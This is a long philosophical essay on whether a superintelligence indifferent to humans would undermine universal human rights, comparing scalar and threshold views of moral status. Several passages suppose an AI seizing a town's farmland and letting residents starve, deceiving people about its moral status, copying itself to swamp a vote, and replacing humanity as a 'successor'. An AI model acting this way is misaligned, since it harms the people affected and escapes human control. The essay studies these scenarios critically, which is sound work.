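# Whether a superintelligence that does not care about humans would undermine universal human rights

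## What the question asks

Human rights are rights that everyone has simply because they are human, whatever their country or religion and whether or not the local law recognises them. They include the right to a fair trial and the rights not to be tortured or enslaved. Philosophers disagree about what gives people these rights, and some suspect that the answer depends on humans ranking above all other creatures. The philosopher Mathias Risse (2018) wrote in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* that the central idea behind human rights, that human life is inviolable, rests on an implicit assumption of "the hierarchical superiority of humankind to other forms of life meriting less protection". Machines that surpassed humans in intellect, and perhaps eventually in morality too, would call that assumption into question.

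Risse also offered an explanation for the assumption. No other creature has resisted humans for long, and animals have at best been kept as pets, livestock or zoo displays. People who listed their rights under those conditions had no reason to ask how humans would fare beside something more intelligent. Risse still held that humans deserve special protection, as entitlements that each individual holds, and that designers would have to make intelligent machines respect those entitlements. When the paper appeared in *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2019, Risse left the sentence about superiority out of the abstract and called the prospect of superior machines "highly speculative".

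### The argument in steps

So the assumption began as a remark, and it takes some work to turn it into an argument. The most direct version runs like this:

1. Human beings have human rights only because they are superior to every other kind of being.
2. If a superintelligence existed, human beings would not be superior to every other kind of being.
3. So if a superintelligence existed, human beings would have no human rights.

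Premises 1 and 2 entail 3, but premise 1 is much stronger than what Risse wrote. "Superior to other forms of life" can mean superior to the animals that humans know, or superior to everything there is. A superintelligence would change only the latter. People would still reason and plan far better than horses do, so anyone who thinks this difference earns people special protection would have the same grounds for thinking so as before. The argument therefore depends on humans being superior to everything, a status they could lose without changing at all, just as the tallest building in a city loses its status when a taller one goes up. It would be strange if a person's protection against murder depended on such a status. Premise 1 still has some appeal, probably because of farming. If higher rank entitles humans to eat pigs, it is hard to see why it would not entitle a superintelligence to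 treat humans in a similar way.

A believer in human rights need not accept even the milder claim that humans stand above other animals. James Nickel and Adam Etinson call this claim the "Special Worth Thesis" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights* and note that only some theorists defend it. A person can affirm both the dignity of human beings and the equal dignity of other species.

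Five accounts of what human rights rest on are relevant here, and all of them are inconsistent with premise 1 as stated. On the threshold view, people have their standing because they have enough of some capacity, such as the capacity to choose aims and act on them, however much more of it another being has. Other philosophers hold that being human is enough by itself. A superintelligence could not take either property away from anyone just by existing. On the scalar view, moral status rises with the degree of a capacity. Premise 1 is still false on this view, because human capacities would not change, but a being with far greater capacities would have a far higher status, and its claims might outweigh human ones whenever the two conflicted.

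On the remaining accounts, rights depend on something outside the individual. Contractarians hold that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would gain by accepting, so they base rights on mutual advantage. Superiority in itself plays no part in their account, but a being so strong that it gains nothing from a deal is a problem for it. Others base human rights on the political and legal practice that people have set up among themselves. A superintelligence would not cancel that practice merely by being smarter, though it might end it by force.

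Premise 2 is also open to doubt, because it does not specify what humans are supposed to be superior in. If human worth lies in the ability to understand moral norms and live by them, a brilliant machine that cared for no one might not surpass people in that ability. Whether a mind could be that brilliant and still not care about anyone is an old dispute, which Risse traced to David Hume and Immanuel Kant.

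None of the three steps involves indifference, so if the argument worked, a superintelligence that adored people would also strip them of their rights. They might live very well, but they would depend on its generosity. Indifference raises the separate questions of whether the machine would honour rights that people still had and whether it could owe them anything at all.

### Rights, duties and moral status

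The phrase "human rights" covers both moral claims and law. People who assert a moral right against torture hold that there are strong reasons to think torture is always wrong and to protect people from it, whatever a particular state allows. The legal right exists because legislatures have enacted it or governments have signed treaties recognizing it. Nickel and Etinson think a right is strongest when it has both moral and legal support.

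The most influential list is the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948), which the General Assembly proclaimed as a common standard for all nations. According to the Kenya National Commission on Human Rights (KNCHR), the Assembly adopted two detailed Covenants in 1966 to complete the Declaration, and these became international law in 1976, after enough states had ratified them. These documents justify human rights mainly by appeal to dignity. The Declaration's preamble begins with the "inherent dignity" and equal rights of "all members of the human family". The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights goes further and states that the rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* presents as characteristic of international law.

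Inherent dignity belongs to its holder whatever else exists, so this wording does not support premise 1. Article 1 of the Declaration raises a difficulty, however, because it adds that human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", which could either describe people or give the ground of their dignity. If it is the ground, this has implications for a being with far more reason than humans and no conscience, but the text does not indicate what they are.

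Most human rights are claim-rights. Leif Wenar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, gives the standard definition: A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to be paid her wages is the same relation as her employer's duty to pay her. That claim comes from a contract and holds only against her employer, whereas a child's claim not to be abused holds against every other person and needs no contract. If B has no duty to refrain from an action, B has what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a privilege, meaning that B may do it and A has no claim that B not do it.

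People have rights against a superintelligence if and only if it has duties to them, so part of the question is whether it has such duties. If it has none, nothing it does violates their rights, however badly they fare. In a 2026 essay, Risse remarked that rights without identifiable duty-bearers become aspirations.

Many accounts of rights rest on the idea of moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. A dog has some if there is a reason not to hurt it for the dog's sake, and not merely for its owner's. Full moral status is the highest degree, which philosophers usually attribute to persons. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, describe its core as a very stringent presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer. In most circumstances,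 this presumption rules out killing one such being to save several others. It can be overridden when a very large number of lives is at stake, but even then overriding it is regrettable. Some philosophers also include strong reasons to help such beings and to treat them fairly.

All who have full moral status have it equally, and it creates reasons for every moral agent, meaning every being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them. Jaworska and Tannenbaum give an intelligent Martian as an example of an agent that these reasons would bind. The definition makes no exception for a Martian that is more intelligent than humans. The word "full" can be misleading, because a threshold view leaves open whether some more advanced capacity would confer a higher status. If one did, people would keep all their protections but would no longer have the highest status.

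### Indifference and the town's farmland

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best humans at almost everything, including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. AI systems already do better than people at many intellectual tasks, but that alone does not make them superintelligent, just as outplaying people at chess did not make Deep Blue superintelligent. Because the definition includes social skills, a superintelligence would understand what people want and fear better than any human does, so if it gave those things no weight, the reason would not be ignorance.

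Suppose a town depends on the farmland around it. A superintelligence wants the land for computers because the ground is flat and a nearby river could cool them. It takes the land and starts building, knowing that the townspeople will lose their income and then their food, and that many will die. It has nothing against them. It would have built in an empty desert instead if that had suited its purposes slightly better.

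This is indifference, meaning that human lives and interests have no weight of their own in the machine's decisions, though they may still count as means. The machine would feed the townspeople if it needed them to lay cables, and stop once the cables were laid. A malicious superintelligence would want them to suffer, so it might take the fields even if it had no use for them, and having a desert to use instead would not dissuade it. A benevolent but misguided machine might also take the fields, abolishing farming to spare people the labour and settling them in comfortable housing with nothing to do that they care about. Bostrom called this kind of outcome a "false utopia", one that people might now judge desirable although it has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. Evidence that the townspeople were miserable would give the benevolent machine a reason to stop and the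 malicious one a reason to continue, but it would give the indifferent one no reason to do either.

*But why would the AI kill us*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI indifferent to people would have no need to spare the earth just because the universe is large and mostly empty. It could use both the earth and the asteroids, as long as each yields more energy than it takes to reach. The essay compares people to horses, whose numbers fell steeply once people had cars, and which remain because some humans enjoy having them around. Nate Soares, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, similarly said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that when a powerful AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people "tend to die as a side effect".

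The moral question supposes a superintelligence that does not care about humans, whether or not a real one would be like this. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky think it unlikely that AI would care about people even a little, as they explain in the online *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom thought that designers could give a superintelligence philanthropic values, and Risse saw no need for pessimism.

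### What "undermine" can mean

Losing the farmland would affect several rights in the United Nations Declaration: life and security of person (Article 3), protection against arbitrary loss of property (Article 17), and food and housing (Article 25). Whether the superintelligence would have *undermined* those rights depends on which of three meanings we give the word.

It may mean that the rights lose their justification. The townspeople would then have no human right to their land or their lives, so what happened to them would violate no such right. Step 3 of the argument asserts this. But human rights also hold against other humans. If the mere existence of a superintelligence removed their basis, a man in the town who killed his neighbour for the last sack of grain would violate no human right either, even if the killing were wrong for other reasons. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has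 a reason to think that the rights would survive at least between people.

The rights may instead stay valid while the superintelligence violates them. The townspeople would then be in the same position as villagers whom an army has driven off their land. Violations, on any scale, do not weaken the justification of a right. The preamble to the Declaration cites the "barbarous acts" of the recent past as a reason for proclaiming human rights, which would make no sense if such acts showed that nobody had any. But only something with duties can violate a right, so a flood that ruined the same fields would violate nothing. If an indifferent machine cannot have duties, the townspeople's rights would bind every human being but not the machine, though whoever built and released it might well have violated them.

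The last possibility is that the institutions that uphold the rights stop working. Article 8 gives everyone a right to an effective remedy from national courts, and Article 28 a right to a social and international order in which all the other rights can be realised. Say that the townspeople sue and win. The judge orders the machine to give the land back, but no police force can enforce the order. After a few cases like that, people stop going to court. How much they have lost by then depends on what human rights are. If the rights are moral claims that courts only help to enforce, the townspeople still have their rights, but without protection. If the rights consist in the practice of upholding them, including the courts, the treaties and the public pressure behind them, the rights would end if that practice collapsed.

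## The view that moral standing rises with mental capacity

Most people think it is worse to kill a dog than a fish, and worse to kill a human than a dog. A natural explanation is that dogs have richer minds than fish, and humans have richer minds than dogs. If that explanation is right, it should also apply to minds richer than a human's, so a being whose mind exceeded a human's by as much as a human's exceeds a dog's would matter more than any human does.

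The philosopher Shelly Kagan defended a version of this view, known as the scalar view, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). The book is about animals, and superior beings come up mainly as an objection that Kagan has to answer. But the reasoning also applies to them, and it is probably the best case for thinking that a superintelligence would outrank humanity.

### Kagan's hierarchy

Kagan uses "standing" for whether a being counts at all for its own sake and "status" for how much it counts. Many writers on animal ethics, whom he calls unitarians, hold that every being with standing has the same status, so that a pain of a given strength and length is equally bad in a mouse and in a human. A unitarian will still rescue a drowning woman before a drowning mouse, because she has more to lose. Kagan thinks her losses also count for more because of what she is, and he would be inclined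 to help her first even if she and the mouse had the same amount at stake.

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, derives the view that moral standing rises with mental capacity from two premises. The first is that the features that give a being standing come in degrees, and some individuals have much more of them than others. The second is that those who have more of them should count for more, unless something special explains why they don't. The second premise is only a default, but it means that anyone who thinks standing stops rising at some point has to explain why. If a creature matters because it can feel and act, it would be odd if having vastly more of those abilities made no difference.

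In a review of the book, Sebo (2019) lists the main features Kagan has in mind as the capacity for well-being and the capacity for agency, meaning the ability to set and pursue goals. Kagan also gives some weight to what an individual could become, as with a newborn, and to what it could have been, as with someone left unable to reason by brain damage at birth. Species as such is not on the list. Kagan imagines a golden retriever that takes a supervitamin and starts discussing its summer plans and writing poetry. It would still be a dog, but it would have a person's status. Nothing in this account rules out moral standing for a computer.

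Kagan's main argument against the unitarians is about fairness. Most people would be troubled if men were extremely well off and women extremely badly off, whatever the total amount of well-being. Mice are far worse off than people, so if they had the same status as people, this gap would be a grave injustice, and people might have to spend money to make mice better off. Kagan finds this absurd and infers that a mouse's claims are weaker than a person's.

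In *Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks*, Crummett (2021) replies with the example of elves in fantasy fiction, who have roughly human minds but live for centuries. Few readers think that society should heavily favour humans to make up for their short lives, or infer that humans have a lower status than elves. People seem to mind inequality much less when it is natural. If they are right, the gap between mice and people is not a problem for unitarians, and if they are wrong, their feelings about mice are not good evidence either. This is a strong objection to the argument from fairness, but it does not weaken Kagan's two premises.

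Sebo, a unitarian, objects more generally that people's intuitions about people and fish are suspect, because people have an obvious motive to rank animals low. If they didn't, they would have to change most of how they live. Elmore (2022), in *Review of How to Count Animals, more or less*, thinks this goes too far. Kagan calls the present treatment of animals a moral horror, which does not suggest that he has that bias. When the comparison is with a superintelligence, the same self-interest gives humans a motive to reject the hierarchy, since they would much rather not have anything above them. Someone who accepts a hierarchy below humans but refuses one above them should be able to give a reason beyond this preference.

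Kagan accepts the hierarchy above. He finds the possibility of superior beings humbling but no worse than that, and according to Sebo, he adds that such beings would still have strong duties to humans. This is reassuring only if they can have duties, and it is doubtful that an indifferent superintelligence could.

Equality among humans is harder for Kagan to justify. Ordinary adults differ in their mental capacities, so the same two premises imply that some should have a slightly higher status than others. Kagan answers that moral rules have to suit those who will use them. Real people are bad at judging one another's capacities and would constantly make mistakes with a finely graded scale. The best rules for them would therefore recognise perhaps half a dozen levels of status, with all ordinary adults on the same one. He would add a few levels if humans ever met superior beings.

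This solution looks fragile once there is a superintelligence. Kagan's levels are few because human judges are fallible, and he grants that better judges could handle more. If a superintelligence could measure every person's capacities accurately and keep track of as many levels as it liked, the best rules for it could rank one ordinary adult above another. Kagan does not draw this conclusion. But such a ranking would damage human rights separately from humans losing the top place, because these rights are supposed to belong to everyone equally. Kagan already allows one exception to this equality. He thinks that some people with very severe cognitive impairments have a lower status than other people, though a higher one than animals with similar minds. Anyone who bases human rights on the scalar view therefore has to give up some of their universality even without a superintelligence.

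### Statuses above personhood

Many philosophers who give people a higher moral status than animals resist the idea that anything could have a higher status than people. Allen Buchanan, for example, holds that everyone with the capacities of a person has the same moral status, however much more capable some of them are. The bioethicist David DeGrazia answered Buchanan with a story set in 2145 about a population produced by generations of genetic modification. Its members typically speak ten or twelve languages and have memories that would be extraordinary today. They are impartial whenever morality requires it, and weakness of will is so rare among them that they treat it as a psychological disorder. DeGrazia calls them post-persons and imagines them debating whether ordinary persons have the same moral status as they do.

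An ordinary person might tell post-persons that both groups can answer for what they do, whereas dogs can't, and that this is the only difference that matters. DeGrazia replies that answerability also comes in degrees. A dog can learn not to bite the family's friends, and a small child can learn not to hit other children, so both are answerable for a little of what they do. If people may give dogs a lower status because dogs are less answerable, post-persons may do the same to people, who are erratic moral agents by comparison. DeGrazia concludes that post-persons would be about as justified in ranking themselves above persons as persons are in ranking themselves above animals.

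That conclusion is conditional, and DeGrazia did not use it to show that post-persons would rank higher. He was tentatively inclined to drop levels of status and let differences in treatment follow from what each being has at stake. His post-persons surpass people morally as well as intellectually. An indifferent superintelligence might learn ten thousand languages, but it would give people's interests no weight, so it would do worse than an average human in the capacity that DeGrazia's argument about answerability depends on.

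Buchanan also argued that nobody can say what a higher moral status would be based on. It is hard to see why someone who does sums faster or remembers more should matter more. Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, accepts that persons cannot describe the basis of a higher status but argues that they should believe in it anyway.

The argument begins with the idea that moral standing might depend on thresholds of mental capacity. A language school sorts its Spanish students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a good deal in ability, but only a large enough improvement moves a student up. Personhood might work like the intermediate class. All persons would then have equal moral standing even though their mental capacities differ, and there could still be a class with higher standing.

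Agar next explains why persons would be unable to say what qualifies a being for a moral status higher than their own. If the qualification is some form of practical reasoning, then someone who properly understood that reasoning could do it, if only haltingly, just as someone who understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can reproduce the main steps of the proof. So anyone who understood the requirement would already meet it. We would expect persons to fail to imagine a higher status whether or not such statuses exist.

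Agar uses induction to decide between these possibilities. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more, so there are already three statuses within the range that people know. Practical reasoning has no known upper limit, unlike knowledge of English, which a speaker could in principle complete. Agar therefore thinks it would be surprising if the short range up to humans contained three statuses and the endless range above them added none. Agar compares this with the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which extrapolates from a single inhabited planet, and considers three observations better than one.

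Three statuses are still very few to generalize from, and the differences between them weaken the induction further. Sheep have a higher status than rocks because they can feel, and persons have a higher status than sheep because they can reason about what they ought to do. Each step adds a new capacity rather than much more of one the lower group already had. So the pattern supports, at most, a fourth status for beings with a kind of capacity that humans lack entirely. It gives little support to a fourth status for beings that merely reason better than humans, and a superintelligence might differ from us only in that way.

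Agar also argues that people should defer to the moral judgement of sincere beings who reason much better than they do, as a middling mathematics student defers to a brilliant one, and that such beings would probably recognise a higher moral status. This argument depends on the beings' sincerity. An indifferent superintelligence that wanted a town's farmland would benefit if the townspeople believed it had a higher status, and it would have no qualms about misleading them, so they would have very little reason to trust what it said about its status.

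### Superhuman AI and the case for a successor

These arguments give a superintelligence more than one way to have higher moral standing than people, and Eric Schwitzgebel describes three in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. An AI might have far more of something that already matters, such as the capacity for happiness or rational thought. It might have some quality that humans can't conceive of, just as sea turtles can't conceive of cryptocurrency. This possibility is close to Agar's idea. Or the AI might be impossible to count. Schwitzgebel imagines a being that can split into a hundred copies and later merge them, and asks whether it should get the consideration due to one person, a hundred, or some number in between.

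Schwitzgebel sees a problem with the idea that having more of a mental capacity gives a being higher moral standing. Nobody thinks that people with intense emotions deserve more consideration than placid people, or that more rational people deserve more than less rational ones. This suggests that standing stops rising once a being has enough of these capacities, so a superhuman AI that has enough would be everyone's equal. The puzzle about counting remains, because it does not require any individual to have higher standing. A million copies of a machine could together outweigh a town even if each copy counted only as much as one resident.

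Some technologists go much further and say that a more intelligent successor should replace humanity. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, argued in a 2023 talk on "AI succession" that people should prepare for AI to take over from them and not resist it. The scalar view seems to support this, because if one superior being counts for as much as a thousand people, a planet full of superior beings would seem a great improvement.

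That argument has several gaps. Almost everyone would save a child before a dog, but almost no one concludes that the world should replace its dogs with children. A being's moral status determines how much its interests count once it exists. It does not by itself give anyone a reason to create such beings, let alone to get rid of others to make room for them. Agar believes in higher statuses but draws the opposite conclusion from Sutton's. He argues that post-persons would be "especially morally needy" beings whose needs would take precedence over human ones, and that since nobody has an obligation to create them, people should avoid the risk. In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the claim that post-persons are possible but disputes that creating them would be wrong. Even if Douglas is right that creating superior beings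 is permissible, replacing people with them would need a separate defence.

The case for replacement also assumes that intelligence determines moral standing. But Kagan's list includes well-being and agency, and an indifferent successor that filled the planet with computers might have no well-being.

### Rank and level

A superintelligence would lower humanity's rank on Kagan's scale but not its level. Humans would no longer be the most intelligent creatures on earth, but the capacities on Kagan's list do not depend on how humans compare with others. A person who can suffer, plan a life or love her children today will still be able to after a superintelligence arrives.

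Some philosophers think that rank matters in itself. Agar asks why it is wrong to sacrifice one person in a medical experiment even when many others would benefit greatly. One possible explanation is that persons are capable of practical reason, which would be true whoever else existed. Another is that persons have the highest status of anyone involved, in which case they would lose this protection if post-persons, who would rank higher, came to exist. Agar thinks the evidence favours the explanation from rank. People feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and in both cases it seems permissible to sacrifice the lower being for the higher.

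But the other explanation fits these examples equally well. Carrots and monkeys rank below the beings that benefit, but they also lack practical reason, or at least have far less of it than persons do. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which a being with full practical reason ranked below another. The only such case is the one in dispute, so the examples give no reason to think that human protection depends on ranking highest.

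*How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* (Terrill 2021) has a similar problem. Terrill places moral status on a scale from zero to one, where one is full status, and supposes for the sake of argument that nothing can exceed it. If post-persons exist and have a higher status than ordinary persons, they must be at one, so ordinary persons must fall below it. Terrill adds that ordinary persons would then have only "rudimentary" cognitive capacities, but this can be true only if "rudimentary" means "less than somebody else's". A woman who can run a hospital before the first post-person arrives can still run it afterwards. Her position has changed because Terrill rescaled moral status to fit post-persons, which is not a reason to treat her any differently.

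What a newcomer could change, on the scalar view, is only how human claims compare with its own.

### Whether a superintelligence would count at all

A superintelligence must have moral claims of its own before they can compete with human ones. Philosophers usually base such claims on capacities that involve feeling, and it is an open question whether a superintelligence would feel anything. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on animals and machines, describes the implications as radical if AI systems soon match or surpass humans in "conscious practical deliberation", especially if the systems are numerous and their interests conflict with human ones. The implications are much less clear if the systems can deliberate this well but are not conscious.

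Kagan thinks a being could have moral standing without being conscious. *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?* (Brouwer and van der Deijl 2020) explains that he holds this view of HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He thinks HAL could have standing even if it had no experiences, and that turning it off forever would wrong it. HAL has goals and acts on them, which is enough for agency as Kagan understands it. On his account, a desire is roughly a disposition to behave in ways that would bring something about if one's beliefs were true. The superintelligence that takes the farmland plainly has desires in this sense. If agency alone can raise a being's status as well as give it standing, the superintelligence might rank very high.

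Brouwer and van der Deijl object that a thermostat also has a goal, and a sensor that detects whether the goal has been met. The philosopher Daniel Dennett was willing to say that thermostats have beliefs and desires. If agency requires only behaviour, thermostats should have a little moral standing, but Brouwer and van der Deijl think they clearly have none. Kagan told them that agency might require more complex representations of the world, but they doubt that there is a principled way to decide how complex they must be. They think that caring about something in the morally relevant sense involves the experience of caring, so a machine that only acted as though it cared would have no moral standing, however intelligent it was.

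The view that moral status requires sentience seems to be the more common one. In *Agential value*, Delon takes seriously the idea that agency without sentience could be a source of moral status, but knew of only one other philosopher, Kagan, who had explored it in any detail. Greater intelligence would not settle the disagreement. Two machines could be equally good at everything, including acquiring farmland, and it might still be that only the one with experiences had any claim to the land.

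There is also an argument that a superior being would have *less* status than people, even if it had experiences. Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, expects that radically enhanced humans will be able to control their own mental states directly, perhaps through optical fibres in the brain and a set of stored moods. Suppose a patient needs an organ and two hospitals each have a willing donor, but only one hospital uses anaesthetics. It is clearly better to take the organ from the donor who will feel no pain. An enhanced donor would be like the anaesthetised one at either hospital, because she could switch off her own pain and fear. Gray also argues that the enhanced should be last to board the lifeboats on a sinking ship, because the freezing water would not torment them and because their greater capacities have already let them get more out of life than others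 of the same age. Gray concludes that moral status depends on vulnerability. The more easily a being can be harmed, the more protection it deserves, so the enhanced would rank below everyone else.

One can accept everything Gray says about the hospitals without ranking the donors. A unitarian would also choose the donor who feels no pain, because she has less to lose, but would not say that her pain matters less. If her implant failed halfway through the operation, her agony would be as bad as anyone's. Gray mentions a 71-year-old woman, Jo Cameron, who feels little anxiety and compared childbirth to a tickle. It would be strange to say that she has a weaker right to life than her neighbours. Gray could answer that status changes only when vulnerability changes along many dimensions, and that Cameron differs from other people in only a few, but the hospital examples would still not require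 a ranking.

Gray's cases are still useful because they show that a greater being would often have less at stake in a conflict, when it is easy to assume that it must have more. If the machine does not get the farmland, it has to build somewhere slightly less convenient, while the townspeople would starve without that land.

### The farmland again

Sebo mentions a simple formula that Kagan discusses, which multiplies a being's well-being by its status. Suppose each person has a status of 1 and the superintelligence, assuming it can fare well or badly, has a status of 100. If it took the farmland, each of the town's 5,000 people would lose 40 units of well-being, a total of 200,000. To outweigh that, the machine would have to gain more than 2,000 units by building there instead of in the desert. It would have been almost as happy with the desert, so it would gain far less than that, and taking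 the land is wrong even though the machine counts for a hundred times as much as anyone in the town.

With a status of a million, however, a gain of just over a fifth of a unit would be enough. The scalar view sets no upper limit on status, and if Agar is right that practical reasoning can always improve, the capacities behind status have no limit either. Kagan also considers versions of the view on which individuals have rights that resist this kind of addition, but the strength of those rights varies with status too. So part of the superiority worry survives, because human claims could be too small to make a difference in a conflict with a being of much higher status. In all other conflicts they would be exactly as strong as before. The man who kills his neighbour for the last sack of grain, for example, would do the same wrong, since both of them still have a status of 1.

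Moral status gives reasons to every moral agent, so a government that had to choose between the town and the machine would also have a reason to side with the machine, and perhaps a duty to help it clear the fields. The machine's indifference would not remove any such duty, just as parents have duties to a newborn that has none to them. On the scalar view, humans could have very demanding duties to a superintelligence that did not care whether they lived.

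## The view that all persons have equal standing above a threshold

Kagan treated ordinary adults as equals only for practical reasons. Defenders of the threshold view think ordinary adults really are equal, because they all have enough of the capacity that matters. On this view, a superintelligence might exceed humans in intellect by as much as humans exceed mice and still have no higher status than an ordinary adult.

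Reasoning, planning and self-control come in degrees, and if people have these abilities in very different amounts, it is not obvious how the abilities could give them equal rights.

### Points inside a circle

The political philosopher John Rawls illustrated this view with a circle in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Some points inside a circle are near its centre and others are near its edge, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a "range property", which something has whenever an underlying quantity falls within a certain range. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher who has defended human equality along these lines, gave the example of New Jersey. Hoboken is just across the river from New York and Princeton is well inside the state, but both are equally in New Jersey, and the state's laws apply equally in both.

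In Rawls's theory, people have equal standing if they have two capacities to a sufficient degree. One is a sense of justice, which *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes as the ability to grasp moral considerations and be moved by them, so that others can rely on the person to cooperate on fair terms. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of a worthwhile life. Rawls thought that almost all humans have enough of both. A citizen who is unusually good at applying principles of justice might make a better judge, but her basic claims on society would be the same as anyone's.

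The geometric model removes the apparent contradiction between equal standing and unequal capacities. A driver who barely passed her test has the same licence as one who made no mistakes, and no one infers that they drive equally well. Carter (2021) similarly argues in *Basic Equality Revisited* that someone can have moral reasons to attend only to the range property without denying the differences underneath. But the model does not prove that people are equal. Being within a mile of the post office is also a range property, and nobody has rights because of it. A defender of the threshold view still has to explain which range matters and why the differences inside it don't.

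### Which capacity counts

Most threshold theorists choose some form of practical reason as the threshold. Immanuel Kant held that beings who can set their own ends by reasoning about what to do have dignity, so others must never treat them merely as means. He contrasted dignity with price, since a thing with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, while a being with dignity has no equivalent. Dignity in this sense is hard to put on a scale, because two beings that are both beyond price do not differ in worth the way a cheap watch and an expensive one do.

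Kant held that every rational being has this dignity, human or not, and his view did not require humans to be the most intelligent of them. In a 1755 book about the heavens, thirty years before his main work on dignity, he speculated that the inhabitants of Jupiter and Saturn might see Newton much as humans see an ape. Nothing in his later ethics suggests that the existence of such beings would lower human dignity.

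James Griffin based his account of human rights on similar foundations. In *On Human Rights* (2008), he argued that these rights protect people's ability to work out for themselves what a good life would be and then pursue it. To do this, people must be able to make their own choices without others blocking them, and have enough education and resources for the choices to be real. On this account, torture violates a human right because it attacks a person's ability to decide something and stick to it, not only because it hurts.

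Allen Buchanan bases equal status on the capacity to hold one another accountable by giving and heeding reasons. Suppose a woman asks her neighbour why he has dammed the stream, and he sees that he owes her an answer. Both have this capacity, so they have the same status even if one argues better than the other.

Tom Regan set a much lower threshold. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value, meaning roughly every being with beliefs, desires, memory, some sense of its future and a life that can go well or badly for it. Many animals qualify, so this is not an account of specifically human rights. But it has the same structure, because a horse and a Nobel laureate who both meet the threshold have equal inherent value.

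Waldron doubted that any single capacity could support human equality and relied on several together, including reason, moral agency and the capacity to love. In *One Another's Equals* (2017), he argued against Hastings Rashdall, an English philosopher who wrote in 1907 that it might be right to sacrifice the well-being of people of other races so that a smaller number of white people could live a higher life. Rashdall thought that some people had a greater claim because they were better at thinking and choosing, though he did not deny that the people he would sacrifice could do both. The case for putting a superintelligence above humanity has the same form, which is a reason to be wary of that case, although a superintelligence's advantages would be real, unlike the differences Rashdall believed in.

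### The machine as a person

None of these capacities depends on what else exists, so a superintelligence would leave the residents of the farming town on the same side of the threshold. Their status would not change on Kagan's scale either, but a machine with a status of a million could still outweigh them all. On a threshold view, being far above the threshold gives the machine no extra standing. If it is above the threshold at all, it is one person among 5,001, with the same right to life as each resident and no greater claim to the farmland than any other newcomer who wants to build there.

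A superintelligence might not even be above the threshold. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar have worked out in detail what it would take for an AI system to be a person in Rawls's sense. They argue that neither of his two capacities requires sentience, so a machine could be a person without feeling anything. Their main reason is that the capacities serve to let people cooperate on fair terms and justify their conduct to one another. They imagine machines that have done their share of a society's work, observed its principles of justice and formed aims of their own. The humans then refuse them any share of what they helped to produce, on the grounds that a being without feelings cannot understand anything. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that nobody could justify this refusal to the machines. They also doubt that sentience could make so much difference, because an upgrade that gave one of these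 machines the faint experiences of a shrimp would then turn it from a thing into a full citizen.

Someone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without experiences will not accept this, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar grant that one could defend abandoning Rawls's conception of the person instead. They also do not think that present AI systems are persons. Language models can analyse moral questions well but are too inconsistent in acting on the answers, and they expect that developers would have to build in the two capacities deliberately.

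Their account implies that the machine that takes the farmland would not be a person, although the people it starved would be. Rawls defined a sense of justice as including both understanding the principles of justice and normally being moved to act on them. An indifferent superintelligence would understand the principles perfectly and could apply them to any case faster than a court could, but it would not be moved to act on them, so it would lack one of the two capacities that personhood requires.

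This result is less comfortable when applied to human psychopaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, accounts that base full status on membership in a moral community might exclude psychopaths, because they seem to lack the required motivation. Yet hardly anyone would deny a psychopath the right to a fair trial. A threshold theorist could protect psychopaths by dropping the requirement of moral motivation. An indifferent superintelligence might then qualify too, but its status would be no higher than any other person's.

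Equality with such a machine would still cause problems. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply giving artificial persons the rights that humans now have, because artificial persons could copy themselves, merge, restore themselves from a backup and live indefinitely. They think a society containing both kinds of person would have to rethink what its members owe one another. Voting is the clearest example. If the town held a referendum on the farmland and the machine split into 6,000 persons the night before, it would win, although no copy outranked any resident. The residents' right not to starve would then matter a great deal, since human rights are supposed to hold whatever the result of a vote.

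Rawls also assumed that people are similar enough in power that none can dominate the rest, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that this might no longer be true. Artificial persons might not need to cooperate with humans, so they might have less reason to agree to fair terms. But a person who can live on fair terms with others still has that ability when someone more powerful refuses to do so.

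### Why differences should stop mattering

Kagan asks why standing should stop rising at the threshold, which is a form of what philosophers call the variations objection. Threshold theorists may rank a dolphin above a mouse because the dolphin's mind is richer, but they say an adult and a three-year-old have the same status even though the adult's mind is also much richer.

The philosopher Richard Arneson made this point with an imagined creature that can barely set ends and choose between simple alternatives. It sets an end only once a decade, three times in its life, and each time the end is just to have lunch now. If setting ends is what gives a being full status, the creature seems to have the same status as a woman who raises a family and runs a business. A threshold theorist can reply that the creature doesn't have enough of the capacity. But the theorist then concedes that the amount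 matters, and it is fair to ask why the amount stops mattering at a level that ordinary adults reach.

The best answer, I think most defenders would agree, is that some amounts matter because they are enough *for* something.

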